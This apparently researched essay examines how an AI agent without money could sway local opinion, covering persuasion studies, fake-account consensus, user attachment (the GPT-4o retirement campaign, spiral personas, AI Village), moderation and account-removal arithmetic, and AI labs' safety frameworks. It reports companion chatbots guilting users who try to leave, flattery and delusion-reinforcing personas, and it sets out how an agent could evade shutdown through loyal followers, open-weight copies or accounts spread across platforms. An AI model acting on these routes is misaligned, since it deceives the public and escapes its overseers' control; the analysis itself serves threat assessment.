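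Even nine may be an overestimate, because the agent can't offer people a dollar, and the researchers thought a university's name had probably helped their advertisements. However, the agent could reply for free to people who have already started a conversation, such as a resident complaining online about lorries, as the posters on r/changemyview had. This would give it a better chance of persuading each person, but far fewer people to persuade.

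Differences in reach probably matter more than differences in persuasive skill. Hackenburg and colleagues note, in discussing their own results, that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each viewer. A model that is twice as persuasive at best doubles the number of people persuaded, while views of the tweets in OpenAI's Fish Food case differed by a far larger factor.

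### Whether it helps to hide the AI

Telling people that they are talking to an AI seems to make very little difference to how much it persuades them. Chen and colleagues randomly told some participants that the chatbot was an AI and had it pose as a human with others. The chatbot's overall effect was 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the difference between the two groups rounded to 0.00. That difference was still too small to detect five weeks later. Waldron describes another study, in which a chatbot's arguments weakened conspiracy beliefs even among participants who thought it was a human expert.

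Disclosing the motive may not help much either. In a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a "Sponsored" label and a warning that some products were on promotion reduced the chatbot's success only slightly, to 55.5%. Telling the model to hide its intent reduced it much more, to 40.7%, presumably because the model couldn't promote products as forcefully while being subtle. Participants already knew they were using a chatbot, so the experiment didn't test the effect of disclosing that.

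An agent that admits to being an AI therefore loses little persuasive power over people who are already listening. But the people in these experiments had agreed to take part, and an AI label could reduce an agent's influence mainly by putting people off before a conversation starts. The Meta advertisements openly invited people to talk to a chatbot, and hardly anyone did. On r/changemyview, an AI that identified itself would also have revealed that it was breaking the forum's ban on AI comments. Pretending to be human probably helps an agent mainly by giving it access to people, since it doesn't seem to make the arguments any stronger.

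### Apparent consensus

Besides trying to persuade people directly, an AI agent with many accounts could make its view look popular. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that large groups of AI-controlled accounts could do this far more convincingly than older bots. They imagine accounts that keep a stable identity and memory, work towards a shared goal in different styles, and adjust to people's reactions with little human oversight.

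In their account, the swarm creates an apparent consensus by planting the same idea in separate communities and adding likes to make it look popular. Real users see what look like unconnected people agreeing, and change their own views to fit what they take to be the norm. Some of them then repeat the idea, so real people spread it alongside the fake accounts.

The mechanism works because agreement between independent people really is evidence. Suppose a resident is undecided about whether the warehouse will bring heavy traffic, and assumes that a neighbour is 1.2 times as likely to complain if it will than if it won't. Twenty independent complaints multiply together:

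1.2²⁰ ≈ 38

If twenty different people wrote the complaints, the odds become 38 to 1, so the resident should be about 97% sure. If one agent wrote all twenty, they deserve no more weight than a single complaint, which would leave the resident about 55% sure. A resident who is 97% sure in the second case is still reasoning soundly, and is mistaken only in believing that twenty people complained.

People also go along with a group for less rational reasons. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line about a third of the time when everyone else in the room had given it. They conformed much less often when a single ally answered correctly. This suggests that one real neighbour who disagrees could undermine an apparent consensus.

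Schroeder and colleagues also cite a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues in which small online groups settled on a name for a picture and planted participants then insisted on a different one. When the planted participants made up about a quarter of a group, they could usually get everyone else to switch. If the same threshold applied to opinions, 20 accounts could shift opinion in a forum with 60 active human members. In a town of 25,000 people, an agent would need more than 8,000 accounts.

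Centola's result may not apply to opinions at all, because the participants earned money by matching each other and had no reason to care which name won. A resident whose bedroom faces the lorry route has a reason to care about the warehouse, and will still have it however many strangers support the warehouse. Another study that Schroeder and colleagues cite, on how norms form and tip, is about groups of AI agents, so it is even less applicable to residents of a town.

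The evidence from real campaigns is mixed at best. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran a large network of fake accounts on Twitter. According to a study that Schroeder and colleagues cite, 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to its posts, and the posts had no detectable effect on opinions. People ran those accounts by hand, and Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI removes the resulting limits on cost and speed. That may be right, but posting faster doesn't by itself reach the other 99% of users. The fake commenters in the Israeli network that Meta removed are also weak evidence, because nobody measured what the network's followers believed.

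Schroeder and colleagues expect these harms mainly on platforms that reward coordinated posting, and they note that people may respond by trusting unverified posts less or by moving to smaller communities. A direct test of whether more accounts are more persuasive would randomly assign real users to see the same argument from either one account or twenty, then compare their views. The AI persuasion experiments described here gave each person a single persuader, so they don't measure how much the other nineteen accounts would add.

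## How AI systems win loyalty and unpaid help

The persuasion experiments mostly tested single conversations, and much of the effect faded within months. Some people, though, talk to the same chatbot every day, and a few have come to care what happens to it. Such people could be useful to an AI agent without money, because they might do things for it for free.

### Loyal to what?

In a hypothetical example, three residents attend the council meeting about the warehouse. Ann comes because the chatbot she talks to every evening asked her to, and she knows it is software. Bill comes to support Martin, who seems to be a friendly neighbour from a Facebook group but is a persona the agent invented. Carol comes because she read the agent's posts and started to worry about lorries.

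If a newspaper reveals that an AI ran the campaign, Bill will probably feel cheated and quit. Ann already knew, and Carol may stay because the problem with the lorries hasn't changed. If someone switches the agent off, Carol can carry on without it, but nobody is left to ask Ann or Bill to come to the next meeting. An agent trying to stay in operation therefore needs people like Ann, while one trying only to stop the warehouse would do better with people like Carol.

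Nearly all the evidence on loyalty is about people like Ann. Followers of the Iranian accounts that posed as Americans were in Bill's position, but nobody has measured how much they cared about the people they thought they were following.

### How attachment forms

People usually take time to become attached to an AI. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes two earlier studies of Replika, an AI companion app. In the first, researchers interviewed 18 users about their relationships with the chatbot, and it mattered a great deal to these users that it seemed accepting and nonjudgmental. In the second, researchers followed 25 users for 12 weeks and found that the relationships generally grew gradually as people kept talking, although some users confided far more than others.

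A chatbot that remembers past conversations builds a shared history with its user. Wu analysed posts by people who wanted to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 2,597 posts gave personal support or a shared history with the model as a reason. About 63% of those posts also mentioned trust or the relationship itself, compared with 37% of all posts that gave a reason. A shared history can also tie a person to one model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a user who had named their chatbot Rui and felt that on any other model "he's not Rui".

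Chatbots can learn to flatter through training. People tend to prefer replies that agree with them or praise them, so a model trained on those preferences learns to produce more of those replies. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. These studies don't separate the effects of flattery, memory and repeated conversation. Doing so would require an experiment that varied them one at a time over several months.

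### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps also have a commercial reason to keep people talking, since many sell subscriptions or advertising. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations per app, a model posing as a user exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies to the goodbye used guilt, pressure or a similar tactic to hold the user back, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.

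The researchers then tried five of these tactics on 1,161 US adults who had just chatted with a purpose-built companion for 15 minutes. Another 1,137 people read a short exchange containing one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Messages the user then sent | Extra seconds in the chat | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
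| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The most effective reply kept people talking by making them curious, and it didn't make them want to quit any more than before. Enjoyment didn't explain any of the extra time they spent. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after the goodbye, and in about three quarters of them the user said again that they were leaving. Many people kept replying only to be polite.

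These tactics kept paid participants with an agent-like chatbot for about 80 extra seconds at most, so the experiment is evidence about holding attention rather than winning loyalty. In a further test, the "one more thing" reply worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. Pleading worked badly on strangers, and an agent that begged new acquaintances for help would probably lose them. Pleading might work better on someone the agent had talked to for months, but the researchers didn't test this.

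### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Many people acted on a chatbot's behalf when OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model since its release in May 2024. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it from the menu. Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, during a question session on Reddit. Within days, the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

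The reprieve lasted six months. In late September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became emotional, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Campaigners called that figure misleading, since ChatGPT kept switching people to newer models and free users couldn't select GPT-4o.

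The campaigners then revived an old petition, posted screenshots of cancelled subscriptions and flooded the comments on one of Altman's livestreams, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). OpenAI removed GPT-4o anyway. Two weeks later, campaigners held a vigil outside its San Francisco headquarters with placards and several hundred paper cranes.

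| What people did | How many took part | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Signed a petition to keep GPT-4o | 23,930 | April 2025 to October 2026 |
| Posted on X with the hashtag #keep4o | 6,270 accounts, with 61,846 posts | August 2025 to March 2026 |
| Signed a petition to publish the model's weights | 472 | February to October 2026 |
| Attended the vigil | About 30 | 28 February 2026 |

Participation fell steeply as the effort required rose. The vigil drew about one person for every 800 signatures on the main petition, although most signers presumably lived too far away to attend. The hashtag count comes from Wu, who left out replies and reposts but didn't limit the collection to supporters, so a few of the accounts may have belonged to critics.

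The campaign's demands also became smaller. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights organisation asked OpenAI to publish the weights of GPT-4o, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone could run it. If OpenAI refused, the coalition wanted it to promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded by October, according to QbitAI.

### Whose power it was

People wrote the petitions, chose the hashtag and travelled to the vigil without GPT-4o organising any of it. The model's manner may still have given it some power in Dahl's sense, because his measure ignores intent and users would have had less reason to protest if they had found the model cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its retirement.

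OpenAI retired GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day, but its announcement gave a longer explanation only for GPT-4o. That suggests people felt differently about GPT-4o. The comparison is rough, though, because far more people had built habits around GPT-4o, which had been the default for more than a year.

Attachment was only one of the motives. Lai examined 1,482 English posts written by 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work, and 6% did both. Rights came up in 27.7% of the posts that complained about losing a choice, compared with 14.9% of the others, but the complaining posts were not clearly more likely to mention friendship or grief.

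Wu's larger collection is similarly mixed. In 46% of the posts that made a demand, the writer wanted OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, and in 42% the writer wanted continued access to GPT-4o. Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of that model, and has so far published only partial checks of the sorting's accuracy, so the four-point gap may mean very little.

Many campaigners were also customers. OpenAI said it restored GPT-4o after some paying Plus and Pro subscribers said they needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. Subscribers can cancel, which gives a company a reason to listen to them. An AI agent that sells nothing has no customers who could apply this pressure.

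The second protest fits this explanation. Posting on X peaked around the February retirement, when few people still used the model, and OpenAI didn't change its mind. But by then the company also believed its newer models had the warmth and creativity users had missed in August, so the loss of paying users may not be the whole reason.

### People who post for "spiral" personas

Some users have gone further and started publicizing their chatbot. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes a pattern that spread on Reddit from about April 2025. A user announces that ChatGPT has "awakened" as a conscious being with its own name, and starts posting long texts that the chatbot wrote. Lopez calls these characters spiral personas because many of the texts treat the spiral as a symbol of AI unity and self-awareness.

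The user and the chatbot then usually begin a project together, with the user doing whatever needs an account. Lopez found people doing several kinds of work:

- posting "seeds", which are prompts designed to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots
- saving "spores", which are files that describe a persona so that it can continue in a new chat or on another company's model
- setting up subreddits, Discord servers and websites
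- publishing manifestos, often in the hope that future models will train on them
- campaigning for AI rights
- copying messages back and forth so that two chatbots can converse

Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT after the move to GPT-5, and about half produced the right sort of persona. But the great majority of cases had started with GPT-4o, and they became common soon after OpenAI updated that model on 27 March 2025. Users often credited ChatGPT's memory of past chats. OpenAI released that feature on 10 April, after the surge had begun, so memory may do more to sustain these relationships than to start them.

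Lopez read through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts. In the comments on the post, Lopez reported recording 115 cases and guessed that the true number was somewhere between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. Lopez looked for striking cases and had no random sample or comparison group, so the search can show that people do this work but not what share of chatbot users do it.

It is even harder to tell whose idea the work was. Lopez found only a few full conversations, so in most cases outsiders don't know whether the chatbot proposed a project or the user steered it towards one. One commenter compared the model to a mirror that enlarges the user's half-formed ideas. Another thought the users might see themselves as giving humanitarian aid to fellow beings in trouble. Lopez answered that altruism was part of it, but that the chatbots had also inflated people's sense of their own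 importance.

Lopez compares many of these personas to parasites because they spread through users while harming them, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, notes that the comparison had mostly been used as a description and asks what it would predict. Some of the harm seems real. One commenter described months of grandiose delusions and very little appetite, which another reader recognised as textbook symptoms of mania.

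All this work seems to have reached few outsiders. Moderators of ordinary subreddits quickly shut down the posts, so users created their own forums, where most readers already shared their interest. The chatbots also had no accounts and could post only what a user chose to copy. An AI agent could do much of that posting itself, so it would need followers for other things, such as making a phone call or visiting the council.

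### What strangers did for the AI Village agents

AI agents asked people for unpaid help in the AI Village, a project run by the organisation AI Digest. Each agent has a computer and internet access, and they share a group chat that visitors can join. In 2025 the organisers let four agents choose a goal, and the agents proposed writing a story. After the organisers hinted that this was a little unambitious, the agents added a plan, suggested by someone on Twitter, to celebrate the story with 100 people in person. On 18 June, 23 people came to a San Francisco park to hear it, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*.

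People did a good deal of the work.

| Task | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a venue | Sent eight emails in 26 days and secured nothing | The organisers told them to stop looking and pick a park |
| Publicity | Made a sign-up form and posted on Twitter | A reader told them that the form was broken |
| Opening accounts | Opened several, including on Twitter | Visitors coached them through tests meant to block bots |
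| Hosting | Asked for a volunteer on Twitter | Larissa Schiavo volunteered and brought a laptop and satellite internet |
| Broadcasting the event | Shared the link | The organisers supplied someone to film it |
| Food | Tried to order pizza without a payment card | A running group nearby happened to have three pizzas left over |

The agents lost time to their own errors. OpenAI's o3 made up a budget and then a mailing list of 93 people, which all four agents spent four days trying to find. The agents ran on models from the first half of 2025, and newer models would probably avoid some of these mistakes. But the one venue that negotiated asked for $7,500, and a better model would still have had no money to pay it.

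People agreed to small requests much more readily than businesses agreed to large ones. Claude Opus 4 emailed two people who had signed up for the event and asked if they would host it, and both agreed. By then Schiavo had already answered a tweet from another agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose Twitter account had more than 400 followers after about 100 posts. A small audience was enough to find a host.

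Schiavo's account of the day, *PRIMARY HOPE*, suggests why a person might help. Schiavo was mainly curious, but also felt it would be good to have an early example of people cooperating with AI. Schiavo also worked with Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious, and so was much more interested in such a request than most people would be. The agents' notes described Schiavo as their "PRIMARY HOPE", and Schiavo felt flattered despite being on guard against treating software as a person. Afterwards, Schiavo felt slightly more inclined to use Claude, the model that had been the most helpful.

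The guests weren't typical either. Most were people Schiavo knew or others interested in AI safety, and one had flown in from Texas. It is unclear how many of the 23 the agents attracted by themselves. Novelty also helped, because AI Digest was promoting the first event organised by AI, and later ones would presumably be harder to attract people to. The project is good evidence that agents can get a few unpaid hours from sympathetic people by asking openly. It is weaker evidence that people become attached to agents, since most guests came out of interest in the experiment.

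### How often attachment leads to action

Nobody knows what share of people who are attached to an AI will do something for it. Estimating it would require counting everyone who feels attached, including those who never post about it, but the studies of GPT-4o and the spiral personas started with people who had already spoken up. The published cases suggest thousands will sign or post something, while far fewer will do anything in person.

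The number of people an AI can recruit depends heavily on the size of its audience. If one person in 1,000 is willing to act, a chatbot with ten million users would have 10,000 helpers, but an agent with 400 followers would probably have none. GPT-4o had its users because OpenAI had spent years and a great deal of money building ChatGPT, so the campaign is weak evidence of what an agent could achieve from a new account.

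People in these cases also acted mainly for the AI itself, by trying to keep it available, spread its persona or win it rights. None shows attached users taking up an unrelated cause, such as opposition to a warehouse, because an AI asked them to. It seems plausible that some would, since people often do favours for friends, but this is untested.

### Who could switch the AI off

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o regardless of how its users felt, and it has done so in stages. Business customers could use the model in their own customised chatbots until 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026). Software developers could still pay for access after that, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that their access will end in January 2027. The campaign delayed the first stage by six months but has not stopped any of the later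 ones.

This is why the demand for the weights matters more than you would expect from its 472 signatures. If OpenAI published them, GPT-4o would become an open-weight model, and the company could no longer switch off every copy. Anthropic has made a more limited promise, to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A stored model does nothing until someone runs it, so Anthropic would keep control.

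Spiral personas are harder for any one company to end, because a user who has saved the text describing a persona can paste it into a rival's chatbot. The commenter who described the delusions had revived the same persona on models from several companies. But someone has to paste the text each time, and the persona disappears from view when that person loses interest.

The AI Village agents ran for two hours a day on computers that the organisers controlled, and their followers had no say in whether they continued. If an agent were built on an open-weight model and even one follower with suitable hardware agreed to run a copy, the original operator could no longer shut the agent down alone. The follower could still stop that copy at any time.

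## Platform moderation compared with payment checks

A social network can remove the accounts an AI agent uses to reach people, though it can't switch off the agent itself. This is the main outside obstacle for an agent without money, because an agent that buys nothing never goes through a bank's checks. Nearly all the evidence on how well platforms remove such accounts concerns people who use AI as a tool.

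### How platforms limit accounts

A platform can first stop a fake account at sign-up, before it reaches anyone. The platform may ask for an email address, text a code to a phone or set a test meant to block bots. But passing proves only that somebody controls a phone number, and large operators can stockpile accounts long before they need them. Meta found an operation in Pakistan that had mass-produced about 575,000 accounts and left most of them dormant, so those had no content for a filter to examine.

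Once an account is active, the platform's software looks at how it behaves. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, lists internet addresses, login patterns, device information and connections among accounts as signals that a platform has and outside researchers lack. Better writing does little to change these signals. Meta identified some use of generative AI in every influence operation in its August 2026 report, and says it found the networks through their behaviour and technical traces. That is good evidence that AI text doesn't prevent this kind of detection, although Meta can't report the networks it missed.

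Rules about what people may post are of limited use here, because a complaint about lorry traffic is lawful and breaks none of them, whoever wrote it. A platform could object only to the use of twenty invented residents to post it. Meta removes influence operations for that kind of deception, regardless of their politics.

A milder measure is to leave a post up but recommend it to fewer people. Shadow bans, like those Reddit placed on many of the Zurich researchers' accounts, are an extreme version. Platforms can easily reverse reduced recommendation, so it suits doubtful cases, but an honest user may never learn of the restriction and so can't appeal it.

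When investigators link many accounts to one operator, they usually remove them all together. Meta says this makes it harder for the operator to return than removing the accounts piecemeal. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes an Iranian network in which fake personas, such as invented political scientists, created posts that other accounts spread. Meta removed the network in late 2025, before it had built a real audience. An agent with one account on each of six platforms would give investigators much less to link, and no single company would see all six accounts.

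Some operators come back under new accounts. Meta uses software and staff to search for them, but companies don't always act on each other's findings. DiResta reports that the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, found that accounts Meta had identified were still active on X, including 81 linked to China.

### What payment checks do differently

| | Payment check | Platform moderation |
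|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before money moves | Partly at sign-up, but often after a post is public |
| Proof of identity | Usually a legal identity behind the account | Usually an email address or phone number |
| Who bears the cost of a missed fraud | Often the bank or the seller | Mostly the people it deceived |
| Effect of a mistaken refusal | The customer tries again or uses another card | The user loses their audience until the platform restores the account |
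| Reversing a mistaken approval | Sometimes possible, through a refund | The platform can delete a post, but readers remember it |
| What remains after a refusal | Nothing, because the purchase fails | Any beliefs that earlier posts changed |

Timing explains most of the difference. A bank that blocks a payment for 100 phone numbers stops the buyer from getting them, but if Facebook removes the agent's account on day ten, residents have already read its earlier posts. Some of the AI's effect on opinion lasted at least a month in the British experiments, and a council could easily vote within that time.

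Some moderation works more like a payment check, blocking an account at sign-up or an advertisement in review before it can change anyone's beliefs. Meta says its software usually blocks advertisements from Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, before anyone sees them. Ordinary posts typically appear immediately, so an operator who pays for distribution can face more scrutiny than one who posts for free.

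The law also gives banks a stronger reason than platforms to refuse doubtful cases. Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and they can face large penalties if they don't. In 2024, TD Bank agreed to pay about $3 billion over failures in its anti-money-laundering controls. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so a platform that overlooks a fake resident will rarely owe anyone compensation.

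Payment checks establish who is paying and whether they may use the money, but not whether the buyer is honest about politics. The network from France and Spain that Meta removed had bought advertisements, so its payments evidently went through. Such checks are a serious barrier to software with no legal identity, but a much weaker one to a foreign agency with a bank account.

### When platforms remove the wrong account

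Platforms could remove more fake accounts if they were willing to remove more real ones. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are fake, and its detector correctly classifies 99% of each group. It will flag 990 fake accounts and 9,990 real ones, so about ten out of eleven flagged accounts will be real. Even if the detector wrongly flags only one real account in a thousand, about half of the flagged accounts will be real.

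A moderation mistake can matter a great deal just before an election. On the Friday before the November 2026 vote, X suspended the campaign account of Dan Sullivan, a US senator from Alaska, because it suspected the account was inauthentic. It restored the account by Saturday afternoon (Marsden, 2026, *Dan Sullivan's X account suspended after being flagged as potentially fake*). Another candidate named Dan Sullivan was on the same ballot, which may have added to the confusion, but X didn't explain its decision. In Florida, Senate candidate Angie Nixon said Meta had temporarily suspended a Spanish-language campaign account (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Meta Faces Election Interference Questions After Angie Nixon's Latino Instagram Is Suspended*).

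In both cases the candidate could recover the account but not the lost campaigning time. A wrongly declined card usually does less harm, although a bank that closes an account by mistake can leave the customer unable to pay rent.

Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. For 200 billion items, that could still mean almost 200 million mistakes. Meta divided its mistakes by everything people posted, including the great majority of items it never touched, so we can't tell from this rate what share of removals were wrong. In the following quarter, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of mistakes.

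### How fast a network has to replace its accounts

Removals force an operator to keep opening new accounts. Suppose the operator wants to keep k accounts alive and the platform removes a fraction h of them each day. The network then needs about as many new accounts as it loses:

new accounts per day ≈ k × h

To maintain 1,000 accounts at a daily removal rate (h) of 0.05, the operator needs 50 new accounts a day, or 1,500 in 30 days. An account lasts 1/h days on average, which is 20 days here. If only one new account in five survives its first checks, as in the invented warehouse case, the operator has to open 250 a day.

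Fifty phone verifications would cost about $5, which an agent without money doesn't have. It might still be able to maintain a network of 20 accounts, since it would have to replace only one a day at the same removal rate.

Followers are much harder to replace. Suppose each account gains g followers a day, and the network has F followers in total. It gains k × g followers a day and loses F × h when the platform removes accounts. Growth stops when the two are equal:

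F = k × g / h

If g is 10, the network stops growing at 200,000 followers. From then on, the platform removes 50 accounts a day with an average of 200 followers each. The operator can open 50 new accounts the same day, but they start with no followers, and the 10,000 people who followed the old accounts won't automatically follow the new ones.

| Daily removal rate | New accounts needed per day | Average life of an account | Accounts that last 30 days | Most followers the network can hold |
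|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 100 days | 74% | 1,000,000 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 20 days | 21% | 200,000 |
| 0.50 | 500 | 2 days | Almost none | 20,000 |

Under this model, a platform might also prefer to remove a whole network at once. Suppose it removes all 1,000 accounts every 20 days instead of 50 a day. It removes the same number of accounts, but the network's followers climb from zero to 200,000 and fall back to zero each time, so the network has only 100,000 on average. The disadvantage is that each account can keep posting until the day it is removed.

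Real removal rates aren't constant. If clumsy accounts disappear within hours and careful ones last for years, a few survivors may hold most of the followers. *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (Tang, 2026) describes an account with more than 200,000 followers, as many as the entire invented network. The account presents itself as a blog about Philippine culture but now posts pro-China material and divisive content about the United States. Graphika, a company that tracks online networks, couldn't tell whether someone had hijacked the account or its owner had sold it. It also found an account that seemed to replace one that X had removed.

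### What X removed in 2026

In August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts in what it called a bot farm. Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* quotes X's statement that 200 of them had posted about AI and energy in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate". They claimed, for instance, that data centres were raising household electricity bills.

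So only one account in a thousand was part of the campaign that made the news. X didn't describe what the other 199,800 had been doing, name an operator or give any figures for engagement. X said in its statement that it suspends accounts that break its authenticity policy, which implies it had suspended these.

Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, looked for the posts in an archive of data from suspended accounts. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that a search for one hashtag from X's screenshots found 90 posts, all from January. Linvill identified at least 59 of the accounts, and none had any engagement. Each had posted two or three times before X suspended it. X's announcement about the accounts had 3.2 million views.

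If X always acted this quickly, an operator would have to replace most of its network every day or two. But this was a crude campaign, and other automated accounts have lasted much longer. Some of the Zurich researchers' accounts stayed on Reddit for months without other users noticing the experiment. The removal rate depends on how an account behaves, and X hasn't published enough data to estimate it.

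In October, X suspended another 13,000 accounts that it linked to influence operations involving Iran, China and Russia. X said it had found them through "proactive sweeps and investigations" (quoted in Sunil, 2026, *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*). The accounts had targeted politicians of various parties. X gave no breakdown by country and did not establish in either statement whether people or AI agents ran the accounts.

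Both totals are small by X's standards. The company told British MPs that it had suspended 800 million accounts in 2024 for manipulation and spam (Cluley, 2026, *Twitter suspended 800 million accounts last year*). At that rate, X suspends 13,000 accounts about every nine minutes. Most of the 800 million were presumably ordinary spam, so the total gives some indication of how many fake accounts people try to run, but very little of how many influence operations X stops.

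Outsiders used to be able to check more of this. In October 2022, Twitter gave researchers the posts from six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. About 84% of the 705,864 tweets had no likes, though the most successful had 31,303 engagements. DiResta, who helped analyze the posts, argues that platforms still remove such networks but no longer let independent researchers examine them in the same way.

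### Doppelganger's returns

Meta first reported on Doppelganger in 2022 and is still removing it. By late 2024 the campaign was running large numbers of crude advertisements, mostly aimed at Germany, France and Israel, without trying to build an audience. It suddenly stopped in late January 2026, then returned in March with the same methods and a new target, Hungary, which was about to hold an election. Meta says it detected the advertisements before the vote and removed the accounts behind them. In late May the campaign went back to targeting France and Germany.

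Meanwhile, the organisations behind Doppelganger had started smaller campaigns. Meta linked the three campaigns in the table to the Social Design Agency, a Russian public relations company, and to ANO Dialog, which Moscow's city government founded.

| Organisation and targets | Accounts, pages and groups removed | Followers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Social Design Agency, aimed at the EU and Ukraine | 21 | 1,300 |
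| ANO Dialog, aimed at Armenia's election and Armenians abroad | 51 | 20,000 |
| ANO Dialog, aimed at Moldova, the United States, Ukraine and African countries | 144 | 8,900 |

These Doppelganger accounts, pages and groups had at most 30,200 followers in total, or about 140 each. The 35 Iranian accounts aimed at Americans had more than twice as many in total before Meta removed them, so Doppelganger's persistence hasn't brought it much of an audience on Meta's platforms.

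Meta concludes that disruption displaces threats and rarely eliminates them. It also believes constant pressure makes the campaigns less effective. The low follower counts fit that view, but a campaign that never tried to build an audience might have had few followers anyway.

Doppelganger can keep returning because it has contractors, websites and an advertising budget. People direct it and use AI as a tool. An AI agent could be just as persistent, since it doesn't get discouraged, but it would have to rebuild each time without those resources.

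### AI companies as a second check

The company that runs a model can sometimes stop a campaign before it reaches a social network. Its model can refuse a request, and the company can ban a customer who keeps trying. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes a ban on a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for posts in the voices of various Americans. DiResta thinks the group was probably part of the network that X announced almost three months later.

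For an AI agent, a ban like this could be much worse than losing a social media account. An agent banned from X can still send emails, but an agent whose model runs on a company's servers can do nothing once the company cuts it off. The company may also have the operator's card details, so a payment check can affect even an agent that never buys anything. But an operator can get around bans by AI companies, like bans by platforms, by using many accounts. The operator behind the Bangladeshi videos used many accounts.

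AI companies disagree about how seriously to take manipulation. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, tracked persuasion as a danger. The April version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three areas, and persuasion isn't one of them. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

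Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even on the list of areas for further research. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider question for society and regulators. That would be partly reasonable, because the harm from a persuasive post depends heavily on how far it spreads, which a test of the model can't measure. But investigations after release find misuse only once it has started.

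OpenAI has since partly brought persuasion back into its plans. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks. The framework defines levels of danger for the other three but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and still prefers monitoring after release. The framework's examples of severe harm include an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, which is far more harm than a cancelled warehouse would cause.

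Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches it if people could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In the tests that Google DeepMind (2026) describes, researchers record people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to no AI, a model explicitly instructed to steer them, or a model without such instructions. The researchers then measure both attitudes and behaviour, which is an improvement on most persuasion experiments.

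Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) treats manipulation as misuse, in which a person uses the model to cause harm. A separate part of the framework covers agents that pursue aims nobody gave them, with thresholds for stealth, situational awareness and AI research. Neither part might cover an agent that persuades people without human direction. The newsletter Frontier Risk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on Google's internal judgement with little outside accountability.

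None of these policies helps much with open-weight models. Once someone has downloaded a model, its developer can't see the requests, ban the user or switch the model off. The user can also disable its safeguards, as the operators of most of the agent-run campaigns did.

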